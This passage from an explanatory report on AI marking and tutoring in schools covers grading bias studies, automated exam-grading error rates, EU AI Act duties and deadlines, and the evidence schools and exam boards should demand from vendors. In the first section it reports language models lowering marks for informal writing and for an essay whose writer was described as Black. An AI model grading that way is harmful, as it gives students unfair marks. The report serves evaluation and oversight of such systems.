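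Unusual wording can also affect the marks a model gives. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that informal writing lowered essay marks from two open models but had little effect in mathematics, where the models gave almost everyone full marks. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) analysed 890 results on marking children's short answers and found that some of the questions easiest for humans to mark were the hardest for models. When Hardy changed one word in a request to ChatGPT, describing the student who wrote the same essay as "Black" instead of "White", the score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. A single pair of responses could differ by chance, but the test is simple enough for any school to repeat a few hundred times.

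Small error rates per answer can also add up to unfair grades. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) tested a system that reads handwritten exam answers. The system wrongly rejected 0.58% of the correct answers, 14 in total. These errors were spread over eight of the 61 exams and would have lowered the grades of three students, about one in 20.

### Rules for schools and exam boards

The EU's AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets a place, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Automated marking counts as evaluating learning outcomes. A tutor that diagnoses mistakes and uses the results to choose the next lesson probably does too, because the Act includes evaluations that steer learning. A chatbot that only explains solutions is probably not high-risk.

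The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay didn't change the duties, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system did start in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

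The Act exempts some systems that only check work a person has already finished. For example, software that flags inconsistencies between a teacher's marks and their earlier marking can avoid the high-risk duties. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, said in 2024 that AI could not be the sole marker of a student's work.

Human oversight will catch few unfair marks if the teacher only looks over a list of scores. A zero for an unusual method looks like any other zero, so somebody has to read the answer.

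### What evidence to ask for

A school evaluating an AI tutor should ask for an exam that students take without the tool, at least several weeks after practising with it, and a comparison group that never had it. The exam should include some question types that the students did not practise. Practice scores and satisfaction surveys are no substitute, since the Turkish students' scores rose during practice and some of them then did worse alone. The vendor should also report how often the tutor's explanations are wrong on the school's own curriculum, with a separate count for cases where the tutor does not have the solution. Experts should check a random sample of all the tutor's messages, including those that nobody complained about. A trial with planted errors would show how many errors students notice, but the teacher should correct them all before the lesson ends.

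A test of diagnosis should include correct answers reached through bad reasoning. It should also include cases with too little evidence for any diagnosis, where "can't tell" counts as the right answer. The school also needs to know how many false alarms to expect for each real detection, given how often mistakes occur in its own classes.

For marking, an exam board should ask for results on its own questions, with at least two examiners marking each answer independently. Kappa is a reasonable first filter. The board should then test the marker on a separate set of correct answers that use unusual methods, informal language or a different layout. Examiners can take these from past appeals and write more. As with the brief checker, no errors on 300 of them would suggest a true error rate of about 1% or less. The board should also count how many students would get too high a grade and how many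 too low.

Those results apply only to the model version and instructions that the board tested. If teachers can edit the instructions, the test should cover likely edits, including a request for stricter marking. Students also need a way to have their answer re-marked by a person who hasn't seen the model's mark. The share of appeals that succeed is useful evidence, but it will understate the errors, because students who don't know their method was valid have no reason to appeal.
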